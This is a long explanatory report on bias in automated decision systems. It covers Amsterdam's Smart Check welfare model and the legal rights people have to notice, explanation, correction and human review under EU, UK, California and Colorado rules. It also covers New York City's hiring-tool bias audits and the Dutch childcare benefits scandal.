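The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were also worse off than women. But by the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants were worse off, because a flag against them was more often a mistake.

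Amsterdam also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which owners rarely do. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that the model's bias came from its staff.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting made things worse for full-time parents and widened the gap in the last row of the table.

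### The live pilot

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. Its members argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the experiment, and the city went ahead.

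During a pilot in 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. Journalists found that the system also disadvantaged applicants with children, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

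Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. A low threshold would explain the extra flags but not the change in direction. The investigators may be part of the explanation, because a flag counted as wrong only if they decided that the case hadn't needed investigating.

Chance may also have contributed, and a figure such as "22% more likely" isn't enough to tell. Suppose half the applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, z would be only 1.8, but with rates of 30% and 36.6%, it would be 2.8. An owner that reports such a gap should publish the numbers of people used to calculate it.

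The published accounts disagree about what caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the tool, says an enforcement employee checked each flag before any investigation. That check could catch a needless flag, but it wouldn't show whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model. The city could have learned that only by having caseworkers screen at least a random share of the applications without seeing the model's output.

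In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

No owner can be certain that a tool is free of bias, because any test will miss a small enough gap. It is fairer to ask whether the tool was better than the caseworkers it would replace. It led to more investigations and was no better at choosing which cases to investigate, so the city had good reason to stop using it even without the bias. But the city then went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were also biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that problem.

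### Assessing the risks before launch

Amsterdam had assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, written instructions to prevent automation bias and arranged training for staff. In its register entry, the city says that Smart Check treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than employees do. The entry marks the tool as out of use, but these claims remained after the city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the project.

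Article 27 of the AI Act will require some owners to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary company that buys a hiring tool is exempt.

The assessment must describe how the owner will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect and how it could harm them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the owner will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The owner must send the results to the authority that supervises AI products and update them when something changes.

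The duty starts on 2 December 2027. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Owners will have to use the final version, and the Commission is looking for owners to try the draft on their own systems. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers researchers unofficial advice on such assessments and discusses the role of participation. Amsterdam's experience supports consulting affected people, because its welfare recipients raised the risk of discrimination well before the pilot.

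Many organisations are badly prepared. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights carried out 38 interviews with developers, owners and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden for its report *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of the developers or owners assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical faults and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Nobody working on employment systems mentioned the right to work, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

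The sample of 38 was small, and the interviews ended in early 2025, long before the draft questionnaire appeared, so the situation may have improved. A more lasting problem is that the interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce the risks. FRA warns that oversight can't be the only solution, since both the system and the people checking it may be biased. It also found little evidence about which other measures work. An owner could write "a trained employee reviews every decision" on the form without knowing whether that employee corrects anything.

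A useful assessment would therefore include the monitoring plan. The company in the hiring example could name the groups it will compare, the ratio and z that will trigger an investigation, and the date by which it will have enough applicants to judge. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". Amsterdam's live pilot supports her point, although the city's trial run shows that an owner can find some bias before it harms anyone.

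### Who can switch it off?

The plan should also name someone who can suspend the tool, and a deputy for when that person is away. Neither should be running the project, because people who have spent years on a system usually see one more thing to try. De Koning understandably wanted another year of testing, but Amsterdam left the decision to an official who had to defend it before the city council.

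If the owner of a high-risk system has reason to think that it presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, Article 26 of the AI Act requires the owner to suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay.

The company can sometimes respond to an alarm without switching everything off. It should first check for missing or miscoded records, then compare the groups within each job, since an overall gap may arise because the groups applied for different jobs. If the gap appears in only one job, the company can suspend the tool there. If a question about career breaks causes the gap, the company may be able to remove the question. If recruiters' overrides cause it, the recruiters need better rules or training, and the tool can stay on. If the tool scores group B lower in every job and the developer can't justify it,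 the company should stop using the scores.

The company may be able to go back to an earlier version of the software, but only if that version doesn't have the same fault and the developer still supports it. The company should settle this in the contract, because it will have little bargaining power during a crisis.

Stopping the tool doesn't help the people it has already rejected. If the log shows that one version marked applicants down for career breaks, the company can have recruiters reread the applications of everyone with a break whom that version rejected, from either group. Some of the jobs will have been filled, but the company can invite those applicants to apply for the next vacancy. A benefits office can do more by reopening claims and paying what it owes.

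After a repaired tool passes a test on the saved applications, the company should let it score new ones for a while without showing recruiters the results. Recruiters will be choosing without the tool then, so the company should keep counting their decisions by group as well.

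## What can people do when they think an AI decision about them was biased?

Suppose the company in the hiring example turns down the payroll clerk whose low score seemed to come from a gap in 2024. She belongs to group B and suspects that the tool is biased. She could be right about the tool even if the bias didn't change her own result. The tool rejected 790 people from group B, and 90 of them would have gotten an interview if both groups had been selected at the same rate. If she knows only that she is one of the 790, the chance that she is also one of the 90 is about 11%.

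A person's own file isn't enough to establish whether an AI decision about them was biased. They may have legal rights to learn more about the decision, and each right may get them different evidence.

### Finding out that AI was involved

Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, had to guess whether AI was involved from clues such as the speed of a rejection. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people if they make significant decisions about them solely by automated means, but that duty may not apply if a recruiter approves each rejection. From December 2027 the AI Act will require owners of high-risk systems to tell people when those systems help make decisions about them.

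*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's rules on automated decisions with Colorado's SB 26-189, both of which take effect on 1 January 2027. In California, a business must give notice by the time it collects the data, and say which kinds of data affect the output and what part a person plays in the decision. Colorado lets owners use a general public notice and requires details only after a decision goes against someone. However, Colorado covers owners of every size, while California exempts most businesses with less than about $28 million in yearly revenue, unless they handle a lot of personal data or depend on selling it for their income.

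Colorado's law, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A language model that summarises résumés for a recruiter might be exempt, although a summary that leaves out an applicant's best experience could harm her as much as a low score.

If a notice that AI was used in a decision includes the software's name and version, the person affected can look for other people assessed by the same software. The notice alone doesn't show whether the decision was biased.

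### Getting an explanation

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of which data a company used in an automated decision about them, and how. The case began when a phone company in Austria refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a mathematical formula alone is not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

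If the company tells the clerk that she would have passed without the 2024 gap in her work history, she knows why she didn't get an interview. If the gap was maternity leave, she may also have a case for sex discrimination. But she still doesn't know whether the tool treats men's gaps the same way, or how many women it has rejected for this reason.

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August and October 2026 and adopted a revised text on 19 November. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required owners to give the main reasons for an adverse decision. An employer could not have cited only its "internal standards", but "credit score and length of employment" would have been specific enough. Owners would also have had to disclose any score used in the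 decision, any inference they had drawn about the person, and the data used to draw that inference.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the October draft by Kerry Thornhill, argues that people need to know more than the category of data. Someone who hears that an employer considered her "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the record showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can check the four-month figure and ask whether the job really needs twelve.

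If the clerk knew her score and the threshold, she could see how close she came. In the hiring example, equal selection rates would have helped only the 90 people who missed the threshold by less than about 0.28 standard deviations. If she missed it by a whole standard deviation, equal rates wouldn't have helped her, although her score could still be wrong.

Businesses would rather not disclose scores. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that people could use scores to work out a model's logic and commit fraud. That worry is reasonable for a fraud detector but less convincing for a hiring tool, because an applicant who learns that the job needs a forklift licence and gets one isn't cheating.

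### Correcting the data

The clerk may find that the system misread a date and that she had no gap. The GDPR gives her a right to have wrong data corrected, and Colorado's law will too. Under Colorado's August draft, her word that the data were wrong would have been enough if the owner had got them from someone else and had no documents to support them.

A correction can also show her how the tool works. The draft defined reconsideration as repeating the decision process with the corrected data, so if her score jumps when only the dates change, she learns how heavily the tool penalises gaps.

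Errors can be a form of bias if they affect one group more often than others. In 2021 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned about background-check companies that match people to criminal records by name alone. It said the practice was more likely to harm Hispanic, Black and Asian people, because their surnames are less varied, so more of them share a name with somebody else. Correcting such an error fixes one person's file, but the company may keep making the same mistake with others.

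The right to correction usually doesn't cover the judgments that matter most for bias. According to Zweifel-Keegan, people in Colorado can't use it to change opinions, predictions or scores. If a manager unfairly gave the clerk two stars out of five, the record is still accurate because the manager did give her two stars.

### Did a person really decide?

Several of these rights depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. If someone did, the owner may owe the applicant much less, so owners have a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do.

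Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, explain her side and contest the decision. EU data protection authorities say in guidelines that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

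The Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

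Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined the role of human reviewers in Uber's decisions to shut several drivers in Britain and Portugal out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. The drivers were therefore entitled to an explanation.

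The SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the score determines the outcome, so it could apply even to a careful loan officer who agrees with nearly every score because nearly every score is right. The Amsterdam test instead depends on how the reviewer works, which is fairer to that officer but harder for an outsider to check.

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have applied since February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the old exceptions, though the rules remain stricter for sensitive data. But they must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". The law doesn't fully define that phrase, but it requires organisations to consider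 how far profiling produced the decision and lets ministers add detail by regulation.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee argues that a reviewer must have enough information and independence to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and enough time to act on that view. This standard is hard to meet. In Wilson's résumé experiment, a moderately biased AI shaped participants' choices almost completely, though they were free to disagree with it.

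California's automated decision rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

The rules Colorado adopted in November start from the opposite assumption, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter (Staney, 2026). If a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption, but one who interviews every candidate and reads their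 work samples probably can if there are records of the review.

| | What counts as real human involvement | What the person gets if there was too little |
|---|---|---|
| **EU**, GDPR Article 22 | No definition in the text. Courts have asked how strongly the decision-maker relied on the score and whether the human part was more than symbolic | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision was allowed at all |
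| **UK**, Articles 22A–22D | "Meaningful" involvement, taking account of profiling | Information, a chance to comment and contest, and human intervention |
| **California**, from 1 January 2027 | Someone who understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Notice, access to information, and either an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| **Colorado**, from 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it | Independent analysis of substantial other information, which the owner has to prove | Notice, an explanation, correction, and human review where commercially reasonable |

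According to Zweifel-Keegan, one of California's exceptions lets an employer withhold both an opt-out and an appeal if it uses an AI tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. An employer may therefore refuse to review a decision that an applicant suspects was discriminatory by claiming that the tool does not discriminate, and the applicant will usually have no data to challenge that claim.

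### The argument over Colorado's presumption

The October draft applied the presumption if a decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the tool for her own reasons would appear to have followed it, and this would happen more often with more accurate tools.

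He is right that a reviewer's agreement with the output proves little. But when the outcome doesn't show whether the reviewer thought for herself, it makes sense to ask the employer for evidence, because the employer can keep records and the applicant wasn't there. The adopted text, as Staney quotes it, applies the presumption once the employer has looked at the output, and treats a decision that departed from the output as evidence of independence. This could tempt an employer to collect a few token overrides, so anyone who relies on overrides as evidence should check whether the reasons for them are sound.

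The Chamber also wanted to exempt tools that only apply cut-offs set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. But the choice of cut-off can widen or narrow the gap between groups, so the exemption would leave a common source of bias outside the law.

Consumer groups thought the October draft was too weak. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called it a positive step but told the attorney general that many of its provisions would still let owners avoid responsibility for harm.

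### What a second look can reveal

The clerk can now ask a person to reconsider the decision. Colorado's statute sets a separate test for this kind of review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, suitable training, access to relevant evidence and enough information about the AI's output, and may not simply defer to that output.

The August draft added that, where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the original decision-maker nor their subordinate. It would also bar senior managers from steering the reviewer or retaliating against them. The owner would have to record who did the review and when, what evidence they had, and why they confirmed or changed the decision. These conditions address several of the pressures that made reviewers ineffective in the Robodebt scheme and in Polish job centres.

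Two examples in the draft show what such a review might find. In the first, a property company uses software to decide whether to renew leases, and the software counts rule violations against a tenant who was later cleared of them. The reviewer must look at her evidence, because the software has no record that she was cleared and rerunning it wouldn't help. In the second, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as designed and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and doesn't need to do anything more.

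The second kind of review would miss a bias like the health-care program's, because that program also worked as designed.

Owners have to offer a review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, this meant weighing the harm to the person and whether it could be undone against the cost of the review and the owner's size. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted the rules to define basic needs as food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to say that lending isn't one of them. A rejected borrower would then have to rely on the weighing of harms and costs, though the draft put the burden of proof on the owner.

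Lenders also complained about the timetable. Their trade association, AFSA (2026), warned that businesses might have two months or less to find and train qualified reviewers and set up record-keeping. They got 43 days between adoption and the start date, though the Chamber had asked for twelve months. The complaint is fair, since a rushed owner is likely to appoint reviewers who approve everything. But the court order in xAI's lawsuit has paused enforcement, and according to Staney the rules were still not final in early December.

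Under the adopted rules, the owner must acknowledge a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". This ban protects the reviewer from automation bias, but it probably also prevents her from using software to compare the clerk's application with others, which is how she would be most likely to notice bias. The review can still help an applicant whose evidence the tool missed. To address a pattern of bias, the clerk should ask the reviewer to pass the case to whoever monitors results by group.

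### Did the officials ask about the tool?

People can challenge what public officials in Britain did without proving that the software was biased. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had tried to make Tameside council reorganise its schools. It held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

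Lawyers now argue that this "Tameside duty" covers AI. *AI in local decision making*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, notes that councils may depend on data they don't fully understand and can't easily question. A council that can't explain where the key inputs came from, or how good they are, may struggle to defend its decision. An official who has never asked whether a fraud score is less accurate for single parents may have similar difficulty.

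The duty has limits. Judges generally let officials decide how much to investigate, and step in only if the choice was unreasonable. A successful claimant usually gets a new decision, which may be the same as the old one. Private employers and lenders don't have the duty.

British public bodies also have an equality duty, which requires them to consider how their policies affect different groups. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, used it to challenge South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. As the UK Human Rights Blog recounts, the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in 2020, partly because the force had not fulfilled this duty. The police had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, either themselves or through an independent expert, and its maker wouldn't disclose the training data. The police pointed out that an officer checked every match before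 anyone acted on it, but the court said that people also misidentify faces and that this check did not fulfil the duty.

The court found that the police didn't know whether the software was biased. It didn't find actual bias, and Bridges won without showing that the software had misidentified him or anybody else.

*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether lawyers can use the Tameside and equality duties to challenge public bodies that fail to collect systematic information. If they can, a claimant who has only their own file could force an agency to produce statistics that later claimants need. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) considers how public law and the equality duty apply to two Home Office tools, one that summarises asylum interviews and one that searches policy documents. In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the summaries were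 inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. An official who relied on one of those summaries without opening the transcript might have made a decision without readily available information.

### Complaining and suing

The clerk can complain to the company, then to a regulator. A complaint costs her little, and a regulator can demand records that she can't (see the next section). Colorado's new law gives owners 60 days to fix a violation.

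A complaint carries more weight if many people make it together. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) describes a case against Uber that began with a complaint from 171 French drivers and a human rights organisation. Uber's software had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud and had blocked some permanently for low ratings. The case passed to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that it had unlawfully made fully automated decisions and had failed to tell drivers about them. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

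Neither this case nor the Amsterdam appeal was about bias. A company can break the rules on automated decisions even if its system is fair, and following them doesn't guarantee that the system is unbiased. The clerk would need to bring a claim under discrimination law to win compensation for discrimination.

The main difficulty for someone bringing a discrimination claim is getting started without data. In EU law, a person who establishes facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview or an explanation. The court ruled that she had no right to see the successful applicant's file, but that judges could count the company's refusal to give any information as part of her evidence. The court had gone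 further in a 1989 case about the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. It ruled that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system isn't discriminatory. Lawyers could make the same argument about an opaque hiring tool, but someone would still have to supply average results for the groups being compared.

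Companies often settle before a court examines the system. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, lost access to the Uber Eats app after Uber told him of "continued mismatches" in the selfies he took to verify his identity. He brought a claim of race discrimination with support from his union and Britain's equality regulator, and Uber paid him a settlement in 2024. Uber said the face check wasn't why he lost access and that people reviewed its results. Because the case settled, no tribunal decided whether the software was worse at recognising Black couriers.

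### Pooling evidence

If the clerk finds 50 other rejected applicants from group B online, together they still can't show bias. The tool also rejected 700 people from group A, who have no reason to join the discussion. The clerk and the others would need to know how many people from each group applied and how many succeeded. A reliable comparison needs hundreds of applicants, and even if they surveyed that many, people with a grievance would be more likely to answer.

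Paired tests avoid this problem because the testers control both applications. If 20 pairs get different results and 15 of them favour the same group, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. But pairs with different results can be rare, and made up only about 6% of the total in Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At that rate, testers would need about 340 pairs, or 680 invented applications, to find 20 that differ. Most employers would notice that many, and sending them may breach a recruitment site's terms.

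Twitter's users could test its software much more easily. In September 2020, some noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favor white faces. One made a tall image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends. The preview showed McConnell, and it still did when the user swapped their positions. Thousands of people saw the results, and many ran their own tests, which were free and took seconds.

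Twitter said its tests before launch had found no evidence of racial or gender bias. Its researchers then ran a larger test and found that the crops departed from an even split by 8 percentage points in favour of women over men and by 4 points in favour of white people over Black people. These effects were much smaller than the most popular examples suggested, perhaps because people shared the striking results and ignored the dull ones. But the users had found a real problem that Twitter's earlier tests had missed. In 2021 Twitter stopped automatically cropping most photographs on its phone app, and its researchers concluded that users should choose how their pictures appear.

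Users can seldom check decisions about jobs or benefits for bias, because they see only their own result. The campaign group Global Witness got round this in 2021 by paying Facebook to show adverts for real jobs to adults in Britain and letting Facebook's software select who saw them. Facebook gives advertisers a breakdown of their audience by sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots, while women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists.

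Global Witness later ran similar tests in other countries and, in 2023, joined women's rights and legal groups in complaining to the equality bodies of the Netherlands and France. In response to such criticism, Facebook's owner, Meta, pointed out that it didn't let advertisers target job adverts by sex. That rule couldn't solve the problem, because the advertiser hadn't asked for men and the software had learned to show adverts to the people it predicted would respond.

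In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex and should have checked its software for such discrimination and prevented it. In October the French Defender of Rights found indirect discrimination and gave Meta three months to say what it would do. Meta rejected the French finding. Neither body can impose a fine, and their conclusions are not binding.

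The tests don't show that any particular woman missed a job. Rights to notice, explanation or review couldn't have helped a woman who never saw the mechanic's advert find out whether she had, because no employer had made a decision about her that she could appeal against. Only someone who could count the advert's whole audience was in a position to complain.

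## What can regulators and auditors find and force to change?

A regulator can often get evidence that an applicant or a campaign group can't. When the Massachusetts attorney general investigated a student lender, her office read internal messages in which staff discussed individual underwriters' biases. Auditors usually lack this power and see only what a company chooses or is legally required to show them.

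### Six powers, from advice to fines

The table starts with the weakest power.

| Power | Bias it can reveal | What it needs from developers and owners |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and standards | None directly, but they tell companies what to check | Willingness to follow them |
| Mandatory audits | Gaps between groups in whatever results the law tells auditors to count | Results for all applicants, with each person's group |
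| Demands for documents and data | A biased target, an unlawful input, or reviewers' unwritten habits | The developer's design and training records, and the owner's decisions, overrides and messages |
| Testing | Whether the output changes with a name or another input | Access to a working system, set up as the owner uses it |
| Orders to correct or withdraw | None directly, though later progress reports may reveal more | A new model from the developer, or new thresholds and review rules from the owner |
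| Fines | None, but the threat makes companies more willing to cooperate | Proof of a breach that will survive an appeal |

An audit of the earlier hiring tool would find the impact ratio of 0.70, but not the managers' unfair ratings of group B. A regulator who saw the developer's training records would learn that the tool had been trained on those ratings, and could ask whether they were fair.

Technical standards are voluntary, but the AI Act presumes that a high-risk system built to the EU's official standards meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

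### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The requirement comes from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which took practical effect in July 2023. An employer may not use one of these tools to screen candidates in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it.

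The auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The city's rules include a made-up example in which the ratio is 0.98 for women and 0.84 for Black applicants, but 0.81 for Black men. Only Native American women have a ratio below 0.80. The tool selected 7 of the 17 in that group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so they wouldn't have to report this one. That is statistically reasonable, but it means the audits provide the least information about the smallest groups.

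The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination case.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Few employers interview as many as half of their applicants, so this can understate the gap in who gets an interview. If the two groups' scores in the hiring example follow bell curves with the same spread, about 56% of group A and 44% of group B score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 0.80, although the ratio at the company's own threshold is 0.70. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that the median measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

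Auditors may also pool data from several employers and jobs, which can hide bias completely. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 280 of 800 from group B for one job. For another job, it selects 200 of 800 from A and 20 of 200 from B. Group B's selection rate is 0.70 times group A's for the first job and 0.40 times for the second, but the pooled data show 300 of 1,000 selected from each group, a ratio of 1.00. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found significant gaps for individual positions that disappeared in the combined figures. It recommends that auditors measure each position separately, although the city's example merges data from several employers.

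### How employers escape the audit

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide it has nothing to audit. Two employers using the same software may have different duties because they describe their recruiters' role differently.

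This exemption assumes that recruiters who are free to disagree with a tool will do so, which Wilson's résumé experiment gives reason to doubt.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers can't tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because an employer that hasn't published an audit may not use a tool of this kind, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. They call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

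Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. The software may be fair, or employers may be withholding bad results. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below 0.80 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. The city can fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for a violation that continues every day, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer with a bad ratio may therefore find it safer to break the audit law than to publish the ratio.

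Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier figure, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and is counted here if even one is below 0.80.

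Missing data make good ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be in group A and 45 of 100 known to be in group B, a ratio of 0.90. If 30 more applicants didn't state their group, and all were rejected members of B, the rate for B would be 45 out of 130, and the ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this worst case for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. The worst case is unlikely, but 28% could still be below 0.80 when they assumed the people with missing data belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else.

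A few audits didn't measure real decisions. The law allows test data if there are too few real records, and one auditor used computer-generated random scores. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so such a test can't show how the tool treats applicants.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department.

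Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that staff told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department seldom used its written procedure for investigations or its option to consult the city's technology office. It blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it had received very few complaints and hadn't looked for violations itself, so it was unlikely to have seen such evidence.

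The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and demonstrations of the software. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent checks if the department keeps its promises, though their firm conducts these bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. Rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, so the department will probably still miss most violations if it relies on complaints.

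### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often made them repay everything they had received, even for small paperwork mistakes. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials checked the high-scoring applications by hand, but that the system gave them no reason for the score.

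An official who knows only that a family is "high risk" will probably look for something wrong, and in a complicated benefit scheme they can often find a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. A human check also can't correct a model's bias if the people doing it share that bias, as these officials did. The data protection authority found that inspectors had used people's second nationality to decide which families to investigate, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

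A list of the model's inputs would have been enough to find this fault without statistics, but the tax office held that list. A parliamentary inquiry later found institutional bias and concluded that officials had hidden information or misled parliament, according to an article submitted to the Maryland General Assembly. It took a lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and several journalists to expose the scandal.

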